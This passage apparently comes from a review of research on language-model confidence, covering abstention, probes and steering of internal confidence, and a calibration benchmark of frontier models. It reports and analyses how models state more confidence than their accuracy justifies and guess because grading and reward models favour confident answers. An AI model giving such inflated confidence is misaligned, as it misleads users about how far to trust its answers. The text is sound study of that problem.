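All these experiments used fixed wording for each type of prompt. The researchers did not test paraphrases, or instructions to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly", which might change the state at the newline or only how the model reports it.

### Stored confidence and token probabilities

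The newline seems to store more than a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were, which would be the simplest possibility. Kumaran and colleagues computed six such summaries, including the average, the lowest and the first token's log-probability. Together they explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the newline's activations explained a further 38%. For comparison, the ratings Gemma gave to the same questions in an earlier run, with the instructions in a different place, explained 40%.

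Steering, patching and noising the activation at the token just before the answer left the confidence rating unchanged, even though the model produces the first word of the answer from that activation. This also suggests that the rating depends on something the model computes after it has started to answer.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A richer evaluation need not be more accurate, and the answer's average log-probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.71. The six summaries also describe only the answer the model gave, not how the model spread probability over other possible answers, which semantic entropy would measure. The 38% comes from layer 40, later than the layers at which the reporting position appears to read from the newline, so the activations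 there may include information that never reaches the rating.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

A model could also use confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with four models and 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. The models first had to choose an answer to every question. They then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

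The main analyses used log-probability confidence, which is the probability a model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than question difficulty or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text did. A ten-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about twelve points.

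To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they measured the margin by which the model gave more probability to its best option than to abstaining. Their steering direction was the difference in average activations between questions with a large margin and questions with a small one. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. When they added the direction at the last token of the prompt, abstention rose to 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, where the model answered more questions that it would otherwise have declined.

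The effect is large, but the researchers may have steered the decision itself rather than confidence. They defined the direction partly by the probability of abstaining, so we would expect adding it to make the model abstain less. They also estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in probability from abstaining to the real options. But the model always chose the most probable option, so this shift is almost the same thing as the decision and can hardly count as a separate step that explains it.

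In another experiment, researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction literally. When its log-probability confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

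Abstaining when confidence is low protects users only if the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for log-probability confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also found no further correctness signal in those activations that helped predict abstention. They conclude that the model's own confidence drives its decision whether to abstain, and that the model has no privileged access to the right answer.

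### Commitment and correctness

Ratings on the ten-step scale also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the analysis controlled for log-probability confidence. This is surprising because the ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined the discrepancy directly. Kumaran, who led all three studies in this section, works for Google DeepMind, and the models tested here include Google's Gemini and Gemma.

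The experiment had two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and then, in a separate call, rated its confidence in the answer. Nothing in this phase mentioned abstaining. In the second, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit, which would send the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran computed

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{correct}}$$

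The first term is the chance that an answer the model later commits to has higher confidence than one it later withholds. The second is the usual AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones. A positive $\Delta$ means confidence predicts the model's decision better than it predicts correctness.

Of the eight model configurations, four answered immediately and four reasoned first. Qwen 3 235B appeared in both groups. The configurations that answered immediately took two multiple-choice tests, and those that reasoned first took the same two plus two harder ones. The table gives the median gap across combinations of model and test.

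| Measure of confidence | Models | Combinations | Median $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category rating | Answering immediately | 8 | +0.13 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | Answering immediately | 7 | +0.20 |
| Log-probability confidence | Answering immediately | 8 | +0.02 |
| Category rating | Reasoning first | 16 | +0.16 |
| Log-probability confidence | Reasoning first | 7 | −0.03 |

The second row leaves out one combination, in which Gemma 4 31B rated more than 98% of its answers at 100. For the models that answered immediately, category ratings predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for log-probability confidence. The gap also persisted when Kumaran removed the advice to be careful from the second phase, although GPT-4o's abstention rate on one test fell from 72% to 35%.

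A positive gap doesn't by itself show that a rating contains anything other than an estimate of correctness. Model C in the ten-question example had an AUC of 0.71. If it committed to every answer it had marked 80% and withheld every answer it had marked 40%, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The gap would then be 0.29, even if its confidence were only an estimate of correctness.

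### What remains after removing log-probability confidence

Kumaran therefore split each rating into a part that log-probability confidence could predict and a remainder:

$$c_i = a + b\,p_i + e_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the stated confidence in answer $i$, $p_i$ is the log-probability confidence, and $e_i$ is what remains of $c_i$ after removing $p_i$. If stated confidence contained extra evidence about correctness, $e_i$ should be higher for right answers. In the models that answered immediately, $e_i$ predicted correctness no better than guessing (median AUC 0.49), but it did predict the decision to commit or abstain (0.64). Removing stated confidence from log-probability confidence instead left a remainder that predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

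Kumaran compares two explanations. In the first, a rating is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when the rating is too low. The remainder would then be noise, which Kumaran argues should predict neither correctness nor the decision to abstain. In the second, a rating also contains a tendency to commit that is independent of correctness, so the remainder should predict the decision but not correctness. The results match the second explanation.

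But the first explanation's prediction holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. Suppose the model bases both on one imperfect estimate. When it overrates an answer, it will give a high rating and also commit. Errors in the estimate would then predict the decision without predicting correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The analysis is good evidence that these ratings add little information about correctness beyond log-probability confidence. It is much weaker evidence that the additional component is a tendency to commit rather than a mistaken evaluation.

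The comparison is also less clear for reasoning models. Their token probabilities near the end of a reasoning trace reflect their uncertainty poorly, and in four of seven combinations the ratings predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence did.

### The decision in the activations

Kumaran fitted two probes to Gemma 4 31B's activations at the token right after the answer, before the prompt that offered the choice to abstain. One predicted whether the model would abstain, with an AUC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUC of about 0.66. At the last token of the question, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision to abstain emerges after the model has processed the options and its answer.

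Some difference between the two probes is expected, because the decision is the model's own output, computed from activations like these, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not have learned. Comparing the probes with the three measures of confidence is more informative. Combined, the measures predicted correctness about as well as the probe did, but scored about 0.12 lower at predicting the decision. The activations therefore contained more information about the coming decision than the model's ratings and token probabilities did, but hardly any more about whether the answer was right.

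The weights of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Miao and Ungar found a similar separation between stated confidence and accuracy in smaller models. Near-perpendicular weights are weak evidence for two separate mechanisms, though, because directions estimated from limited data in thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway.

Kumaran then tested whether the activity associated with ratings could change the decision. One direction came from the difference between answers with high and low ratings, and another from the difference between answers with high and low log-probability confidence. The two overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. To isolate what was specific to the ratings, Kumaran subtracted the overlap:

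$$v_{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

where $v$ is the rating direction and $\hat{u}$ is the log-probability direction scaled to length one. Steering toward low confidence along $v_{\perp}$ at the point of decision made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. The part specific to log-probability confidence also changed abstention, so both kinds of confidence appear to contribute. Only Gemma 4 had this test. In Gemma 3 the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, which left too little that was specific to either.

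### Self-evaluation and readiness to commit

The study of stored confidence describes the state after the answer as a sophisticated self-evaluation, while the later study calls it readiness to commit. In both accounts, the state forms before the model has processed any request to rate the answer or abstain, and it contains information that the token probabilities lack. The accounts differ on what that information is about. A sophisticated evaluation should help to recognise errors. The 38% figure can't show that the state does, because it measures variation in ratings, and anything that affects ratings would add to it, including a bias toward answers that look familiar. Kumaran's results suggest that, in models that answer immediately, most of the extra information doesn't help to recognise errors.

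Both sets of results could fit a single mechanism, in which the model evaluates each answer imperfectly and then uses that evaluation both to rate the answer and to decide whether to stand by it. "Self-evaluation" would then describe how the state arises, and "readiness to commit" would describe what it influences. The evaluation can't fully determine whether the model stands by an answer, since GPT-4o's abstention rate halved when only the wording of the later prompt changed.

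The two readings make different predictions about stakes. If a mistake would have worse consequences, a model should be less ready to commit to an answer, but the answer is no less likely to be right. A researcher could tell a model before it answers that mistakes have serious consequences, and check whether its ratings fall while its accuracy stays the same. Kumaran's comparison of cautious and neutral prompts doesn't test this, because the models received the prompts after giving their ratings.

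## Why stated confidence runs above accuracy

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

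Part of this pattern can arise without any bias toward confidence. A model that stated 80% confidence in every answer would be overconfident by 20 points on a test where it got 60% right, and underconfident by 15 points on one where it got 95% right. Michael and colleagues describe this as regression to the mean. Confidence ratings are a noisy measure of accuracy, so they change less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

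To vary only the difficulty, researchers in one study asked language models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models then estimated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers computed the real chance from official US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. Across all margins, five reasoning models averaged 53.5% against a real chance of 54.2%, while six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%.

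A model's stated confidence falls only slightly as questions get harder. This explains why the gap between confidence and accuracy widens on hard questions, but not why ratings are near the top of the scale to begin with. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the high ratings: the model fails to use its internal signal of whether an answer is correct, a small group of components pushes the ratings up, or training and grading reward confident answers.

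### A correctness signal that the rating doesn't use

Miao and Ungar argue that a model's activations contain good information about its likely accuracy, but the model is overconfident because it doesn't use that information when it states a number. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to solve a problem, only to rate their confidence that they could solve it, or to give the rating and then solve it. They took the activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

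An accuracy probe on the solve-only prompt gave scores that correlated at 0.80 with the share of attempts the model got right. A second probe, on the rate-only prompt, predicted the confidence the model would state. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in ratings. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

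Miao and Ungar also computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activation on questions with low ratings from the average on questions with high ratings. They computed an accuracy direction the same way, using questions with low and high accuracy. With the rate-only prompt, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15. These figures and those for the probes come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

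They call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect, and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for a sign that it is doing well. But they recorded the activations before the model had done any reasoning, and the joint prompt asked for the rating first, so only the instruction to solve the problem could have caused the difference. The angle is also an indirect measure of the confidence the model goes on to state. A more direct test would be to check whether the AUC of the ratings falls below 0.5, as it would if the reversal made the model state more confidence on problems it was less likely to solve.

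### What a low cosine can show

As with Kumaran's probes, near-perpendicular weights are weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Two random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{3584}$, or ±0.017, so the two lists of weights are about as unrelated as random ones.

The probes could still measure closely related quantities, because they read activations from different prompts. Suppose the model stores a single estimate of its chance of success in the first number of the activation when it is about to solve a problem, and in the second when it is about to give a rating. The probe weights would be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so their cosine similarity would be zero even though both probes read the same estimate.

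Even on a single prompt, the cosine isn't the best measure. What matters is whether the two scores rise and fall together across questions:

$$\mathrm{corr}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the probe weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which measures how much each value varies and how much pairs of values vary together. This correlation is guaranteed to equal the cosine only if activations vary equally in every direction, which they don't.

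Miao and Ungar give better evidence in an appendix to the paper. They used one shared set of activations to find ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. The confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its predictive power after they removed the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96% after they removed the confidence directions. Removing a probe's own ten directions eliminated almost all of its predictive power, so those directions did contain the relevant information.

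This supports the claim that Qwen2.5-7B's ratings depend little on the accuracy signal. It doesn't show that the two are completely separate, since the strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets was 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers. The accuracy signal was also weaker in this analysis, explaining only about 17 to 28% of the variation, so there was less of it for the ratings to overlap with.

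A failed readout would explain why ratings don't follow accuracy, but not why they are too high, since ratings that ignored accuracy could just as easily be too low. Without steering, the base models' average ratings were between 19 and 67%, depending on the model, the question set and the experiment. The instruction-tuned versions, which have had extra training to behave as assistants, averaged between 63 and 88%. Miao and Ungar found the separation in a base model, so the height of the ratings seems to depend on something else.

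### Steering ratings toward the probe's estimate

To build their steering direction, Miao and Ungar asked the model each question with 11 versions of the rating prompt. One told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and another told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activation in runs with ratings below 25% from the average in runs with ratings above 75%. This controls for topic and difficulty. They say it also controls for the framing of the prompt, but the high and low ratings for a question came from different framings, so the direction may partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

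The direction also changes confidence ratings on questions other than those used to find it. When the researchers pushed up a direction found with mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating on trivia rose from 24% to 77%. When they pushed it down, the average fell to 6%. The same procedure had much less effect on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its average from 59% to 64% or lowering it to 53%. Directions from base models also changed the ratings of the instruction-tuned versions, and could lower Llama's from 88% to 11%.

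The proposed repair has two stages. A probe first estimates the model's chance of solving question $q$, which becomes the target rating $c_q$. The researchers then look up how hard to steer. They had already measured the average rating $g(\alpha)$ at each steering strength $\alpha$ on separate questions, so they invert that curve:

$$\alpha_q = g^{-1}(c_q)$$

In Llama, for example, a steering strength of −0.5 brought the average confidence rating on mathematics problems to about 29%, so the method would use roughly that strength for a problem with an estimated 29% chance of success. The researchers averaged 50 steered ratings per question and tested the method only on mathematics.

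| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Average error per question, unsteered | Average error per question, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 20 points | 11 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 40 points | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 37 points | 12 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the four to seven that the paper claims. All the information about accuracy comes from the probe, which the researchers fitted to graded answers, and steering only turns the probe's estimate into text. A developer with such a probe could show users its estimate directly, without the extra runs, but the comparison of methods leaves out this simpler option. The result shows that a model's stated confidence can follow an accurate estimate supplied by an outside system. It is weaker evidence that the model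 would state accurate confidence by itself if some internal obstacle were removed.

The probe also runs on the prompt before the model answers, so its estimate can't help a user choose between two conflicting answers. Any warning based on a question's difficulty has the same limit.

### Components that push ratings up

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that make a rating high. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), they studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. A rating is hard to trace back through a network because it can be any of a hundred numbers, so the researchers measured a preference for high ratings over low ones:

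$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score the model gives to the first token of the number $c$, before it converts scores into probabilities. $H$ contains six high ratings from 70 to 99, and $L$ contains six low ones from 0 to 30. Changes in $D$ correlated with changes in stated confidence, with a coefficient of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

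The researchers then took questions the model had got wrong and replaced its answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. For example, when a model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", the researchers changed this to "politician". The correct answer sometimes raised the model's confidence, but the main analysis used only cases where confidence fell sharply.

Zhao and colleagues scored each connection between components by multiplying the change in its signal between the two versions of the prompt by the sensitivity of $D$ to that signal. Keeping only the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, recovered more than 70% of the difference in $D$ between the two versions. Removing only those connections reduced $D$ by 74 to 79%. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across different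 sets of questions.

This is good evidence that a small part of the network produces most of the preference for high ratings in these cases. It is less clear whether that part produces *over*confidence, because the researchers identified it using only wrong answers. It may raise ratings for right answers in the same way.

A control experiment on Qwen clarifies the role of these components. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with four different things and measured the average change in $D$.

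| Replacement for "architect" | Example | Average change in $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whatever the replacement was. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence depends on the answer it gave rather than on what is true, which resembles Kumaran's finding that ratings track commitment to an answer. But confidence would also fall this way if the model were mistaken. If it gives "architect" the highest probability, it should be less confident in any other answer, including the right one. The components could therefore be passing on a wrong estimate rather than adding unfounded confidence.

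The conclusion is also limited because the main analysis excluded wrong answers for which the truth *raised* confidence. When the researchers repeated the search on those answers, none of the top ten components were the same. Some other part of the network may therefore respond to correct answers, and the main analysis would have missed it.

### Better calibration without better warnings

Zhao and colleagues next tried to lower ratings by changing the ten most important components. They either replaced each component's output with an average from the prompts with substituted answers, or subtracted a multiple of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The table gives the steering strength with the lowest ECE in each case. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

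| Questions | Model | ECE, before / after | Brier score, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about entities) | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 / 0.111 | 0.430 / 0.130 |
| PopQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 / 0.020 | 0.495 / 0.161 |
| NQOpen (search queries) | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.551 / 0.103 | 0.485 / 0.159 |
| NQOpen | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.507 / 0.088 | 0.453 / 0.199 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.281 / 0.188 | 0.310 / 0.263 |
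| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.171 / 0.074 | 0.265 / 0.242 |

In a check on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced ECE from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA.

These gains don't necessarily help a user to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model has accuracy $a$ and states the same confidence $c$ for every answer, its Brier score is

$$(c - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

Replacing the components' outputs with averages gave Llama an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161 on PopQA. If Llama answered about 20% of those questions correctly, it could have got almost the same scores by stating 20% confidence every time. At exactly 20% accuracy, that constant rating gives an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, but it has the same defect as Model B's ratings in the ten-question example.

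With gentler steering, at a strength of 0.5, Llama's ECE was higher, at 0.063, but its Brier score was lower, at 0.146. With 20% accuracy, no constant rating can score below 0.16, so these ratings must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Choosing the setting with the lowest ECE would then have discarded useful information about which answers were right. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUC, which would measure this separation directly.

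They also compared their interventions with simple corrections to the model's stated confidence. One of these, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a probability. The researchers fitted it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. It had a lower ECE than either intervention in all four combinations of model and dataset they compared, including 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. This result is consistent with how they present their interventions, as evidence about mechanism rather than as the best way to calibrate a model.

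### Preference training and the model's own answers

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which usually includes training on human preferences. People compare replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites Leng and colleagues (2025) as finding that reward models often favour high-confidence replies whether or not they are right.

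Even a slight preference for confident answers can lead a model to overstate its confidence. Suppose the reward is a score for the answer plus a small bonus that grows with the stated confidence. The model then gets the highest reward by always stating 100%, however likely it is to be wrong. A squared-error penalty instead favors stating the actual chance of being right. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.40 if it states 100% and 0.24, the lowest possible, if it states 60%. Developers can train models with this kind of penalty.

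Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on exam questions. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. Tuning raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and using the usual chat format added another 0.027. With both changes, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B.

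When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, the tuned models again did worse, with an ECE of 0.41 to 0.71 in the chat format, compared with 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models. The base models were also poorly calibrated, so tuning can't be the only cause. Tuning also combines several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences.

In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. The difference was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. This effect differs from the one in the Feilden example, where the answer changed but always appeared as the model's own reply. Only the attribution changed in this experiment,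 so an estimate of whether the answer is right can't explain the difference.

One proposed method is to present a model's answer as the user's when asking the model to rate it. This improved calibration in nearly every comparison, but the test favoured the method. The models rated all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers they rated were wrong, and any general reduction in confidence would have lowered the expected calibration error. Users usually ask about the one answer the model chose, which is right much more often, so the same reduction could make the model underconfident.

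### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) describe a related pressure in training, which favours giving an answer, even a wrong one, over admitting ignorance. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of ten questions can expect two points if it guesses and none if it declines. A model that developers select or train on such scores will therefore learn to guess.

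Deducting points for errors changes the best strategy. If each wrong answer costs $k$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, guessing pays only when

$$p - (1 - p)k > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and guessing on the ten questions would give an expected score of −6. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%.

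Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it only partly explains inflated confidence ratings. It ignores the confidence a model states, so a model that guessed and honestly stated 20% would score as well as one that stated 95%. Such grading could still raise ratings indirectly if models learn from many examples of firm answers and few of doubtful ones. A reward for confident wording is a better candidate explanation because it acts on the rating itself.

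### Stated confidence in frontier models

Small models often state nearly the same confidence every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of three to nine billion parameters give ratings near the maximum more than 90% of the time when the prompt only asks for a percentage. Several larger commercial models do better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered mathematics, physical situations, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a given day. The table shows some of the results, along with those of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

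| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole rating scale and was *under*confident on all four kinds of question, so a tuned model need not be generally overconfident. The test may have made good calibration easier, because the prompt explained that 25% means a random guess and a quarter of the questions required a random guess. But Flash-Lite had the same prompt and did by far the worst, even though it was newer than several models that did better.

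More recent models still differ widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90% or higher for all 123 of its answers. Its ratings averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged about 92% and was right 89.4% of the time. Its ratings of 90% or more were accurate, but only 13 of the 20 answers it rated between 80 and 89% were right.

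This evidence is weaker than that from the larger studies because Sánchez is the only author, works for a company, and used few questions. His own audit also found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the models may have been less overconfident than these figures suggest. When relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, 72% of the answers graded wrong across all six models had confidence ratings of 80% or more. This fell to about 50% after provisional corrections to the grading.

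Sánchez also gave some of the models an easier quiz about charts, and their ratings changed little. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating was 97.9% on the quiz, where it got 97.1% right, and 98.5% on the document questions, where it got 82.9% right. It looked well calibrated on the quiz only because the questions were easy enough for its accuracy to match its usual rating. Fable 5 also got 97.1% right on the quiz, but its average rating was 89.3%, slightly lower than on the harder document questions.

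We can't predict how overconfident a frontier model will be from results in models of three to eight billion parameters, since even models from the same company differ severalfold in ECE. Those results are more useful as hypotheses about mechanism. Miao and Ungar leave open whether accuracy and stated confidence remain separate in larger models. Kumaran's similar result in Gemma 4 31B makes it plausible that they do, though it concerns decisions to abstain rather than confidence ratings. Outside researchers can't test this in closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol because they can't access the activations. They can still measure whether a model's ratings fall when its accuracy does, on the kinds of questions its users ask.

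## Hedging in ordinary answers and training models to express doubt

Most users never ask a model how sure it is, so the only doubt they see is what the model writes unprompted, such as "I think", "possibly" or "I don't know". By default, models rarely express doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked five Gemini and GPT models for one-sentence answers to factual questions. None of the models hedged, even on questions where their answers changed when the researchers asked again.

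### Matching a hedge to the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues call a response faithful if its wording matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. They split a response into $n$ assertions and compute

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a}\bigl|D(a) - C(a)\bigr|$$

Decisiveness, $D(a)$, is the probability a reader would give assertion $a$, judging only from the response. Confidence, $C(a)$, is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict $a$. A second language model is used to estimate both. If a model states a birth year without hedging and half of its other answers contradict it, $F$ is 0.5.

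A model that always sounds certain would score well on easy questions, where its answers rarely vary. The researchers therefore use a measure called cMFG, which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and gives each bin equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on cMFG, and the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With instructions to hedge when uncertain, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one dataset and GPT-4 reached 0.63, but no other result was above 0.6.

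Models released later did little better. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used ten datasets to test 16 of them, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple requests.

Both studies treat 0.5 as the score for wording that ignores confidence. This is true of wording that is always firm, but a model that hedged every answer at the level of "possible", with $D = 0.5$, would score

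$$1 - \int_0^1 |0.5 - c|\,dc = 0.75$$

A score can therefore rise well above 0.5 just because the model hedges more, even if it hedges its most and least certain answers equally.

The most effective prompts that Liu and colleagues propose describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure entities, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Prompts with only the hedging examples reached about 0.69 and 0.67, so most of the gain came from encouraging hedges. Human annotators preferred the new answers to those from a simple hedging prompt 83% of the time, but they could have done so even if the hedges weren't on the answers that needed them.

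The choice of judge also affects the scores. Liu and colleagues compared judges' decisiveness scores with human ratings of hedging phrases and found a correlation of 0.67 for their own set-up and 0.21 for the earlier one from Yona and colleagues.

### The direction that controls hedging

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of hedging in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They prompted each model to hedge when uncertain, sampled several answers per question, and had Llama-3.1-70B rate how decisive each answer was. An answer's verbal uncertainty is one minus this rating. The rating instructions assigned an uncertainty of 0.2 to "I think", 0.4 to "I'm not really sure about this, but I think", and 1 to a refusal to answer.

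The researchers then took the questions with the highest and lowest average scores and recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They defined the hedging direction at each layer as the difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to length one.

From the middle layers on, the directions from three question sets were very similar. Adding the direction to the activations at every token made all three models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. The effect was smaller in Qwen, whose activations are larger, so adding a vector of the same size changes them proportionally less. A direction from one question set also changed how much the models hedged on the other two.

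A language model had both chosen the questions and scored the results, so both steps might have shared a bias toward some other property of the text. To check this, Ji and colleagues selected questions instead by how closely the answers resembled a list of phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". The resulting direction had the same effect on Llama.

The direction may represent declining to answer more than hedging. For their later steering experiments, the researchers defined uncertain questions as those scoring at least 0.9, a level that mostly refusals would reach on the judge's scale. They also note that the models rarely hedged without refusing in their ordinary output. The direction therefore probably runs from firm answers to refusals, with hedges in between. In one example, a model correctly named the Harlem River as the third river around Manhattan. Under moderate steering,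 it still named the river but wrote that it wasn't certain. When the steering was twice as strong, it wrote that it could not verify the name.

### Firm wording with high internal uncertainty

Ji and colleagues measured the model's internal uncertainty with semantic entropy, the variation in meaning across sampled answers. They asked Llama ten times which famous piece of music appears in the opera *The Tsar Sultan*, and got ten answers with different meanings. Each has a share of 0.1, so

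$$H = -10 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$$

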